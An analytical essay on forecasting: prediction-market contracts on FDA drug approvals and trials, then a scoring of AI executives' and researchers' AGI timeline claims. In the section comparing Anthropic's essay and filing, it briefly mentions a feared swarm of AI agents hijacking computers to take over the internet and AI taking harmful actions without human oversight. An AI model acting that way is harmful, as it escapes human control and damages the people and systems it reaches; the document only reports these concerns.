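The Swedish company Camurus sought FDA approval for Oclaiz, a treatment for the rare hormonal condition acromegaly. Polymarket's contract on the approval stood at 82 cents before the FDA refused on 10 June 2026, then fell to zero overnight, according to Webull's *Kalshi Will Let Traders Bet on FDA Drug Approvals*. People who had bought "no" at that price got back more than five times their money, but there were few of them, since Polymarket's *FDA approves Camurus' Oclaiz?* shows only $3,377 in total trading.

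The FDA objected to unresolved problems at another company's factory, not to Oclaiz's efficacy. Similar problems had blocked approval in 2024. Polymarket's own analysis found that factory problems caused seven of the nine refusals among its settled contracts. Unicycive Therapeutics then received its second refusal over the same kind of problem on 30 June. Trial data alone was therefore a poor basis for pricing these contracts.

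In mid-June, soon after Kalshi opened its contract on FDA approval of the cancer drug ivonescimab, the best bid was 54 cents and the best ask was 62, according to CoinRithm's *FDA decision* (2026). The midpoint implied a 58% chance of approval, but nobody had traded. The FDA refused the drug on 15 November, as MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026) reports, which counts as "no" under Kalshi's rules. The reason was medical. Ivonescimab had delayed tumour growth in its phase 3 trial, HARMONi, but the trial hadn't shown a statistically significant gain in how long patients lived.

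Treated as forecasts, 82% and 58% have Brier scores of 0.67 and 0.34, both worse than a constant 50% forecast would have scored. Reporters write about refusals because they are surprising, so these cases aren't evidence that drug contracts are overpriced in general. A fair test would need every settled contract. The ivonescimab quote was also five months old by then, and no one had traded at that price.

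### A forecast from base rates

Base rates, or how often similar events have happened in the past, are well documented for drugs. The best-known figures come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), which the trade association BIO produced with Informa and QLS Advisors. The report covers 12,728 cases in which a drug either advanced to the next stage or left development. The table gives the percentage of drugs that advanced at each stage.

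| Field | Phase 1 to 2 | Phase 2 to 3 | Phase 3 to filing | Filing to approval | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 52.0% | 28.9% | 57.8% | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| Blood disorders | 69.6% | 48.1% | 76.8% | 92.9% | 23.9% |
| Neurology | 47.7% | 26.8% | 53.1% | 86.7% | 5.9% |
| Cancer | 48.8% | 24.6% | 47.7% | 92.0% | 5.3% |

The last column is the product of the others. The rates change over time. In an earlier edition, which covered 9,985 transitions in 7,455 drug programmes, the chance of approval after filing was 85.3%. The blog Live in the Future cites that edition in its discussion of Kalshi's pilot.

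Consider a contract on whether the FDA will approve a cancer drug, now in phase 3, by the date its maker has announced. Four things have to happen, and each probability assumes that the previous steps succeeded:

1. The trial meets its goal, say 53%.
2. The company files for approval, say 90%.
3. The FDA eventually approves the drug, 92%.
4. The approval comes by the contract's deadline, say 65%.

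BIO's 47.7% for phase 3 covers the first two steps together, and splitting it into 0.53 × 0.90 is only an illustration. Multiplying all four probabilities gives 0.53 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.65 = 0.285, so a fair price is about 29 cents. Without the deadline, it would be about 44 cents.

The last factor matters so much because BIO counts a drug as a success if the FDA ever approves it, even after earlier refusals, while a contract with a deadline resolves "no" if approval comes too late. The FDA has now refused Oclaiz twice, and Wall Street expects approval in 2027, according to *Camurus' hormone disorder drug expected to be approved in 2027* (Narasimha Chari and Santhosh, 2026). If that happens, BIO will count the drug as a success, but everybody who bought "yes" in June will still have lost.

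The 65% comes from Kalshi's prices on FDA approval of gedatolisib, a breast-cancer drug, as listed in June 2026 in Solflare's *Will the FDA approve gedatolisib for advanced breast cancer?*. Kalshi offered a separate contract for each of five deadlines, so the prices together form a cumulative curve showing the probability of approval by each date.

| Approval before | Price | Rise since the previous deadline |
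|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 22% | |
| 1 August 2026 | 55% | 33 points |
| 1 October 2026 | 66% | 11 points |
| 1 January 2027 | 73% | 7 points |
| 1 July 2027 | 84% | 11 points |

Traders thought the drug was most likely to be approved in July, and gave a 55% chance of approval by the end of that month. They gave an 84% chance of approval by the following summer. If the drug was approved by then, the implied chance that approval came by the end of July was about 65% (55/84). This estimate comes from one drug at one moment, so anyone with a better record of delays can replace it.

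Retatrutide's chance of approval rose much more steeply with the deadline. In June, Kalshi's prices were 17% for approval before 2027 and 85% before 2028, according to CoinRithm (2026). Polymarket's price for the earlier deadline was 12%. A trader could have bought "yes" on Polymarket for 12 cents and "no" on Kalshi for 85, paying 97 cents for a pair that would return a dollar if both markets resolved the same way. Fees, a six-month wait and the small amounts available on Kalshi explain why nobody made the trade. CoinRithm put total trading in Kalshi's retatrutide contracts at about $118.

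Facts about a particular drug can move a forecast far from the base rate. Cancer drugs awaiting an FDA decision are approved 92% of the time, which is odds of 11.5 to 1. Kalshi's 58% for ivonescimab is odds of about 1.4 to 1. The lower figure would be justified if the known facts about ivonescimab were about eight times as common among cancer drugs that the FDA refuses as among those it approves. This seems reasonable, because the drug's maker had filed without a significant survival benefit after the FDA had told it that one was necessary. Part of the gap also reflects the deadline, because the contract required approval in 2026.

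### What a share price implies

Investors were betting on drug approvals long before Kalshi existed, by buying and selling shares. Let S be today's share price, H the expected price after approval, L the expected price after refusal and p the chance of approval. If investors care only about average returns, then S = pH + (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p = (S − L)/(H − L)

Summit's shares closed at $14.15 on Friday 13 November, according to RTTNews' *Summit Therapeutics* (2026). The FDA refused approval that Sunday, and on Monday morning the shares were down 10%, which makes L about $12.74. The result depends heavily on H, which was never observed because the FDA did not approve the drug. The shares had already dropped 93 cents on Friday, so the table also gives the result for Thursday's close of $15.08.

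| Assumed price after approval | Implied chance, Thursday | Implied chance, Friday |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 72% | 43% |
| $17 | 55% | 33% |
| $20 | 32% | 19% |

The range of 19% to 72% is too wide to be very useful. Before the decision, an analyst would narrow it by estimating how much ivonescimab's sales in this one type of lung cancer would add to the company's value, but that requires forecasting prices, patient numbers and competitors. Using Monday's fall also relies on hindsight, because investors might have expected a bigger or smaller one.

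A company's other business also affects its share price. Summit Therapeutics (2026) reported that it was testing ivonescimab in several other cancers and had just received $2 billion from AstraZeneca for a stake. Summit's value therefore differed only modestly between the two outcomes. Akeso, the Chinese company that invented the drug, had licensed the American rights to Summit, yet its shares fell 22.1% on the same news, more than twice as far as Summit's.

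Kalshi uses this weakness as a selling point, since a shareholder can be right about the science and still lose money, while a contract depends on a single question. Integrity Research adds that share options have a similar limitation, because their prices reflect a share's total possible movement, not the chance of one event. But far more money backs a share price than an untraded contract.

Comparing a prediction market's price with the company's share price can expose a doubtful price. Camurus's shares fell 5% after the Oclaiz refusal. If Polymarket's 82% chance of approval was right and the shares were fairly priced, approval would have raised them by only about 1.1%, since 0.82 × 1.1 is roughly 0.18 × 5. If investors had instead expected a 5% rise, the implied chance of approval was 50%. A reader who knew how much American sales of Oclaiz mattered to Camurus could have judged which rise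 was more plausible.

### How well specialists predict trials

People who run clinical trials are poor at forecasting them. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin et al., 2022) reports a survey of lead investigators who had recently registered a trial. The 740 who replied, about one in six of those asked, estimated the chances that their own trial would meet its main goal, recruit enough patients and finish on time. Their average Brier score on the main goal was 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. They scored worse on recruitment (0.38) and on finishing on time (0.52, the same as giving 72% to events that never happened).

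The investigators tended to give higher chances to the trials that succeeded, but their estimates were consistently too high. People who have just launched a trial have reasons to be hopeful, and those who answer a survey may not be typical.

Oncologists forecasting other people's trials did no better. For *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin and another group of colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to each forecast five ongoing trials in their own field. On average, the specialists expected 34% of the trials to succeed, close to the actual 40%, but they could barely tell which ones would. Their average Brier score was 0.29, against 0.19 for an algorithm trained on past success rates. Averaging their forecasts improved the score to 0.25. The study covered only about 15 trials, so the exact scores could easily have been different, but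 it gives little reason to prefer a specialist's forecast to a base rate.

Share analysts are harder to assess, because they seldom publish a probability. For example, BioSpace's *Summit's PD-1xVEGF rejected by FDA in lung cancer* reports that analysts had been optimistic about ivonescimab's approval after Summit gave the FDA extra survival data in September. After the refusal, Daina Graybosch of Leerink Partners told investors that the application had always been at risk. These views could both fit a drug with a 60% chance of approval, so nobody can score them without probabilities recorded in advance.

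The reliability of a company's guidance on dates depends on whether the company controls the remaining steps. On 3 August AriBio said that it would report AR1001's results in the fourth quarter and present them at a conference starting on 16 November. The last patient had already made the final visit, so only the data analysis remained, and AriBio reported the results on 16 November. Camurus, by contrast, was waiting for the FDA to decide on Oclaiz. The FDA decided on its target date, 10 June, but did not approve the drug, so anyone who had treated the target date as the date of approval was wrong by months or more.

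### Who knows the result early

Many people learn something about a trial before the public does. An independent safety board reviews interim results and can see which patients received the drug. Fenwick's *Prediction Markets Are Creating a New Insider Trading Frontier* also lists statisticians, central laboratories, research contractors, factories, consultants and the relatives of all these people. According to PharmaVoice, David Tsai, who manages clinical operations at the biotech company Scribe Therapeutics, estimates that over 100 people are involved in a typical multicentre study. The POLARIS-AD trial had about 230 sites in 13 countries.

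Kalshi bars trial staff, data monitors, FDA regulators, drugmakers' employees and enrolled patients from its drug contracts, according to *Betting sites take on FDA drug approvals, trial results* in Becker's Hospital Review. Verifying a trader's employer will catch someone who works for Gilead, but critics point out that Kalshi doesn't have every trial's staff list, so a nurse at one of 230 hospitals might go undetected. *Prediction markets are putting a price on pharma's secrets* (Mukherjee, 2026) suggests that drugmakers may need to scrutinise outside partners.

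Share traders have exploited such information for years, and some have gone to prison. Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital, was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2014 for trading on confidential results from an Alzheimer's trial. Prosecutors put the profits and avoided losses at about $275 million, according to Steptoe. In January 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, charged a clinical consultant who allegedly bought a drug company's shares while holding its unpublished trial data.

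Prediction market contracts may let an employee of a private company bet on its drug, even though the company has no listed shares to trade. Fenwick also warns that an unexplained jump in a contract's price could reveal a result and move a listed company's shares before the company announces it. The early information would be useful to the public but a problem for a company with a duty to control disclosure.

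So far, the US government's criminal cases over prediction markets have involved a soldier and a Google engineer, but no one from the drug industry. Insiders have little to gain when trading is this thin. Someone who knew of the Oclaiz refusal in advance could have made 82 cents on every "no" contract bought at 18 cents, but few were available in a market with $3,377 of lifetime trading. Matthew Eisenberg, who chairs health policy at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, is less worried about bribery than about a market that pays for leaks, according to Media Drum World's *Measles is now a betting market, and nobody is quite in charge* (2026).

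Regulators haven't settled on a response. Michael Selig, who chairs the CFTC, has praised drug contracts as a way for patients to insure against future treatment costs, and his agency is considering new rules on which contracts to block as contrary to the public interest. In November 2026 the Democratic senators Angela Alsobrooks and Ron Wyden asked the health department, which includes the FDA, for its correspondence with the exchanges and its internal communications about staff taking part in these markets. The CFTC can supervise Kalshi's pilot but not Polymarket's drug contracts.

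### The dispute over betting on trials

Critics worry most about recruitment. Melinda Chu, a physician who has helped run trials, told Fierce Biotech about a hypothetical small company that needs 20 patients to get its next round of funding. If a low market price deters four of them, the trial stalls for reasons unrelated to the drug. Paul Windisch, a researcher in radiation oncology, describes in *Clinical Trial Prediction Markets* how a misleading price might arise. One hospital enrols five patients, all of whom happen to do badly, and a member of staff bets against the drug. Patients elsewhere see the price fall and assume it reflects results across the whole trial.

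Kalshi waits until enrolment closes before offering a contract on a trial, which addresses the risk to recruitment but does less about patients already taking part. AR1001's contract was available when the pilot launched on 16 July, but the last patient didn't complete follow-up until 27 July, and more than 1,250 people have since continued in an extension study. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, objects to any betting on an active randomised trial, because patients who see a low price might drop out and staff might unconsciously behave differently.

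Prediction markets could also weaken blinding. Patients and doctors in a blinded trial don't know who is getting the drug, so that their hopes can't affect the results. FDA guidance generally restricts interim comparisons between the groups to the safety board and the statisticians who prepare them. A public market price could partly undo these protections if staff traded on their impressions. Fischer has suggested speeding up science by letting people who already take a drug for one condition bet, from their own experience, on whether it will help another. If people inside a blinded trial did the same, the price would reveal information that blinding is meant to hide.

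Tsai worries that people who bet on trials could tamper with them. For instance, a pharmacist who had bet on a cancer trial could alter the rate of an infusion. According to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'*, Kalshi spokesman Jack Such replies that short sellers, who profit when shares fall, have far larger incentives to see trials fail. Short sellers do have more money at stake, but Windisch finds the comparison only partly convincing, because stockbrokers usually check identities more strictly and a large drugmaker's share price seldom depends on a single trial. The comparison is weaker still for private companies, because nobody could easily bet against their trials before prediction markets.

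A contract with $3,377 of trading gives almost nobody a reason to corrupt a trial, but its price is a weak forecast. Enough trading to produce good forecasts would also make cheating worthwhile. A thinly traded contract can still do harm, because a rival or a short seller could push its price down for a few hundred dollars and then advertise that price as the market's opinion.

Joshua Pederson, whose 12-year-old son is in a cancer trial, objects on moral grounds. A failed trial means that patients will suffer or die, and he thinks nobody should root for that to collect on a bet. Kalshi says it won't list trials in which all the patients are minors. Such's reply about short sellers also applies here, though it shows only that the practice is old. Public opposition has been modest so far. Tsai's petition for a ban had fewer than 200 signatures when PharmaVoice reported on it.

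The pilot doesn't fit well with the two benefits that supporters claim for patients. Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of the genetic-testing company 23andMe who advised Kalshi without pay, says that prices could help people see which trials are most promising, but Kalshi opens a contract only once it is too late to join the trial. Selig's insurance argument would need a market deep enough to cover the cost of a treatment, and patients enrolled in the trial can't trade.

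The case for better public forecasts is stronger, because companies and banks keep their own estimates private and the specialists' scores suggest that even a modest improvement on individual judgement would be useful. Kalshi based its approach partly on an internal market at Eli Lilly in the early 2000s, which Alpheus Bingham, then a scientist there, helped to build. Lilly's market pooled what employees knew about the company's drugs. The public version has to exclude a drugmaker's employees, so it loses much of that knowledge. It relies on outsiders reading public documents, who could still have noticed Oclaiz's factory problems or AR1001's earlier result.

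Windisch would allow markets once recruitment has ended, provided that exchanges check traders' identities. He suggests asking, for example, whether a cancer drug that has slowed tumours will also prolong life. Cancer specialists could answer that question from published data, and ivonescimab's approval depended on it. Kalshi's published plans go further. They include early-stage trials, where less is publicly known and a forecast would add more, and drugs from small companies, which Chu fears a low price could ruin.

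## Timelines stated by executives and researchers

Benjamin and colleagues could score cancer specialists' forecasts of drug trials because the specialists gave percentages. Heads of AI companies seldom give percentages. Their public statements range from firm-sounding dates to remarks that something "could" happen, and how much a reader can conclude depends heavily on the wording.

### Dates, chances, possibilities and conditions

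Timeline statements are most informative when they give a probability and a deadline. In January 2026, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. This gives one point on a cumulative probability curve, and anyone can score such forecasts after collecting enough of them. But "within the decade" could mean by 2030 or by 2036.

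Anthropic has published a date for powerful AI without a probability. In March 2025 it told the White House science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The word "expect" could mean a probability of 55% or 95%. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and wrote that he knew of no other AI company with an official timeline.

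Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", according to Fortune (2025). This is a claim about possibility, so it will still have been true if 2026 ends without AGI. Someone who put the chance at 10% by the end of 2026, and didn't expect it to reach 50% until 2040, could honestly say the same.

Forecasters can also attach a condition to a timeline. Suppose a researcher gives a 70% chance of a milestone by 2028 if AI companies don't deliberately slow down, and 20% if they do. With a 40% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. Quoting the 70% as an unconditional forecast overstates the probability by 20 points. A market price on the same milestone already reflects the chance of a slowdown.

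### Numbers behind the words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack. In a 1964 essay, he recalled asking the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

Experiments have found the same problem among readers. The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer described one in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on sentences that differed only in the phrase for probability. They agreed about "better than even" but gave widely different figures for most of the others. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the wording of the UN's climate reports, in which "very likely" means more than 90%. Readers typically gave lower figures, even with the definition in front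 of them.

Greenblatt reads Anthropic's "we expect" as a probability above 50%, and phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track" as perhaps above 25%. He assigns about 50% to the forecast as a whole. This choice affects scoring because, if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, a 55% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.30 and a 95% forecast gets 0.90.

### What the executives said and what happened

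| Who and when | Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, he hoped | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed, though some teams at Anthropic got there |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 |
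| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does the work of all software developers within a year | Due in January 2027 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Due between 2031 and 2036 |

Amodei's claim about code is the best documented. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", but he did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

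His prediction was far off for the industry as a whole. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but these figures are too far below his prediction for better data to make up the difference.

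Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff pressed him. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was probably closer to 90% if scripts that people run once and discard also count.

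In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. VibeCodeHQ, citing Anthropic's paper *When AI builds itself*, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at the company, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Amodei's predicted date was therefore at least several months too early, even by the company's own count, but he was right about a change that many people doubted. Greenblatt suggests reading the original claim as about a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42.

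Even a correct forecast of how much code AI would write would have been a poor guide to productivity. In autumn 2025, AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, but employees estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

Musk's dates for general AI have been the most clearly wrong. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous online list, marks his 2025 claim as wrong because no system had shown superiority across every kind of thinking. By November 2024 he was predicting AGI by 2026. He also said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020.

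Amodei's earlier forecast is harder to grade. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years, an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a generally well-educated person. Taken literally, that came true roughly on time. Many listeners took it as a forecast of general AI, and on that reading the date slipped about 11 months in 19, from early 2026 (the middle of his range) to about January 2027 (the middle of Anthropic's range in March 2025). Musk's self-driving forecasts slipped roughly a year for each year that passed, so they carried almost no information about timing.

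Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mostly avoids giving dates against which his predictions could be checked. In early 2025 he wrote that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view". He has also said he can easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of today's economic tasks "in the not very distant future", according to Fortune. Inhumain lists him as predicting AGI in "a few thousand days", but the September 2024 essay it refers to was about superintelligence. Altman called that timing possible and added that it might take longer. Second-hand lists often omit such qualifications, so grading a prediction fairly requires the original wording.

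### Forecasts about medicine

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses "could" in its claim about disease and does not define "cure", but the claim can still be tested against the usual pace of drug development. *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the median time in clinical trials for innovative drugs at 8.3 years. At that pace, a cure approved by September 2031 would have entered trials in mid-2023, and one approved by September 2036 would have to enter by mid-2028. Meeting the 2031 date therefore requires either much faster trials or drugs that are already in trials, most of which will fail. Even if AI finds many new drugs by 2028, patients could still be waiting for them to get through trials.

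AI drug companies have done better at getting molecules into trials than at finishing the trials. OpenAI credits the British company Exscientia with producing the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials, in under 12 months. Insilico Medicine reported taking a lung-disease programme into phase 1 in under 30 months. By late 2023, AI-focused biotech companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into trials, but by mid-2025 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had got through phase 3. OpenAI's admission of this is more credible because it wants drug researchers as customers.

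Hassabis's forecast was about Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind and that he also runs. A company largely controls when it starts a first trial, but Isomorphic still missed the date.

### Why an executive might say sooner or later

Money is the clearest reason for optimistic timelines. Fortune noted in 2025 that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's share-sale filing, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. A company with those commitments needs investors to believe that much more capable AI is coming soon. Short timelines also attract press coverage, whether they are presented as a promise or a warning, and help with recruiting,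 because people who think AGI is near want to work where it is being built.

Executives also have incentives not to state timelines that are too early. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. Greenblatt argues that Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger from AI partly depends on outsiders trusting what it tells them, so a habit of exaggeration would hurt the company. Rivals can also contradict an early date in public. At Davos, Hassabis shared a stage with Amodei and gave a longer timeline.

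American securities law penalises materially misleading statements to investors, but courts generally tolerate vague optimism. A 1995 law protects forecasts by listed companies when they come with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic's executives currently have more reason than usual to be careful.

Short timelines don't always help a company's sales pitch. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The call might lead to regulation that none of them wants, which is evidence that it wasn't pure marketing. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion. Investors can also take a warning that a product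 is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful.

### The same company in an essay and in a filing

In a September essay, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic filed for its share sale on 26 October.

Anthropic described a similar danger in the filing. It said AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that progress might outrun its ability to evaluate new models, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). It also referred to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither KSAT's article nor CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a timeline for any risk.

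The difference in tone doesn't prove that either document is insincere. Lawyers write risk factors to cover whatever might go wrong, and a date would only add a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing compared with its public statements. But he also finds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. That plan is better evidence of what the company believes than any sentence about risk, because Anthropic is spending money on it. The spending doesn't establish a date, though, since Anthropic would need much of the same computing power just to serve its customers.

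### Researchers who publish probabilities

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. Two of the group's members, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland, have left an unusually complete record of when they expected AGI, which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates below. Each is a median, the date by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of AGI arriving.

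| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2022, Lifland moved his forecast earlier because he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests. In 2025, he and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts later. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Kokotajlo said in November that progress was running behind the scenario.

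Several newspapers, including The Guardian, made the delay look larger than it was by comparing the scenario's date, which was the year the group had thought most likely, with new median figures. The two measures differ when there is a long tail of later dates. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades, the most likely single year is 2027 but the median is 2029. Some newspapers also presented Lifland's settings in the group's online model as Kokotajlo's view.

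The forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their dates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They estimated how quickly the gain from AI was doubling and extrapolated until it was large enough for an automated coder.

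The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

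Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The 1.7-fold estimate also put AI progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, a year after Kokotajlo had said progress was slower than the scenario.

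They then tried several ways of projecting forward:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
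| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They rely mainly on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures, so an error about Anthropic would shift most of the dates at once. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, described their explanation of the old model's failure as highly preliminary, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under".

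### Aschenbrenner's essay after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its many specific claims make it a useful test. The table grades the main ones on evidence available in mid-2026.

| Prediction | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | About 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks |
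| Computing power and better algorithms together add about a factor of ten a year | On track | Roughly right, with large scatter between models |
| Investment heads for a trillion dollars | On track | Ahead of his projections |
| Open models fade and secret algorithms protect an American lead | Wrong | Chinese open models were three to six months behind |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open | Strong at coding, unproven at whole research projects |
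| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Growing involvement, no project |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027 to 2029, then superintelligence in the 2030s | Too early | None yet |

Whether Aschenbrenner's one failed prediction really failed depends on how strictly a reader takes the wording. The best models are still proprietary, as he expected. But he argued for locking down the laboratories because rivals would otherwise catch up, and they came close anyway. His rough figure of about $100 billion a year in AI revenue also looked too high in spring 2026, when reports put OpenAI near $25 billion and Anthropic just under $20 billion. Anthropic then took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $67 billion a year. The November update has made his date for AI researchers look more plausible, although his 2027 deadline is still a year away.

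### Knowledge or bias

Company leaders see new models months before anyone else does. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. AI researchers in general were less accurate. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

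AI company leaders' timelines may be biased because people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to found or join AI companies, and they then gain from saying so. 80,000 Hours judges that the leaders have been too optimistic, perhaps by only a few years. In the table of executives' claims, every deadline that has clearly failed was too early. If the executives were merely uncertain, some of their dates should have been too late.

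Both explanations can be true, and outsiders can tell them apart by measuring something insiders have also estimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes measuring AI's effect on staff productivity. Greenblatt would shorten his timelines substantially if the effect were much higher than he thinks, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it were much lower.

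Anthropic's staff supplied a number to check. In a poll of 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that the company's most capable model multiplied their output by about four. VibeCodeHQ reports that by the second quarter a typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025. METR (2026) showed how to turn the growth in code into a speed-up for researchers:

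U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here M is the growth in code output, g is how much AI raises productivity per hour of coding, U is the overall speed-up, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and σ is how easily extra code can replace other work. When σ is close to 1, the formulas reduce to U = M^β. If coding took a third of a researcher's time, eight times as much code gives an overall speed-up of 8^(1/3) = 2. If it took half, the speed-up is about 2.8. Setting σ to 0.5 or 2 barely changes either answer.

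By this calculation, the staff's fourfold estimate was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Even the lower figures may be too high, because people use AI to write low-value code they wouldn't otherwise have written. But the staff were right that the effect was large. Greenblatt had expected research engineers to be only about twice as fast by early 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by then at around 6%, partly because he thought large speed-ups were further off.

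Mowshowitz complains that forecasters needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been telling them about their own pace. His complaint is partly fair, since the companies' claims were directionally right and the AI Futures Project's model was not. But outsiders couldn't tell those claims from the ones that had proved wrong. Greenblatt suggests trusting precise figures in official technical documents, which several people check, over remarks in interviews.

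Greenblatt would call Anthropic's main forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot almost fully automate AI research, do the remote scientific work of most laboratories, or do most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast could still turn out right, but he wants Anthropic to admit the error if it doesn't.

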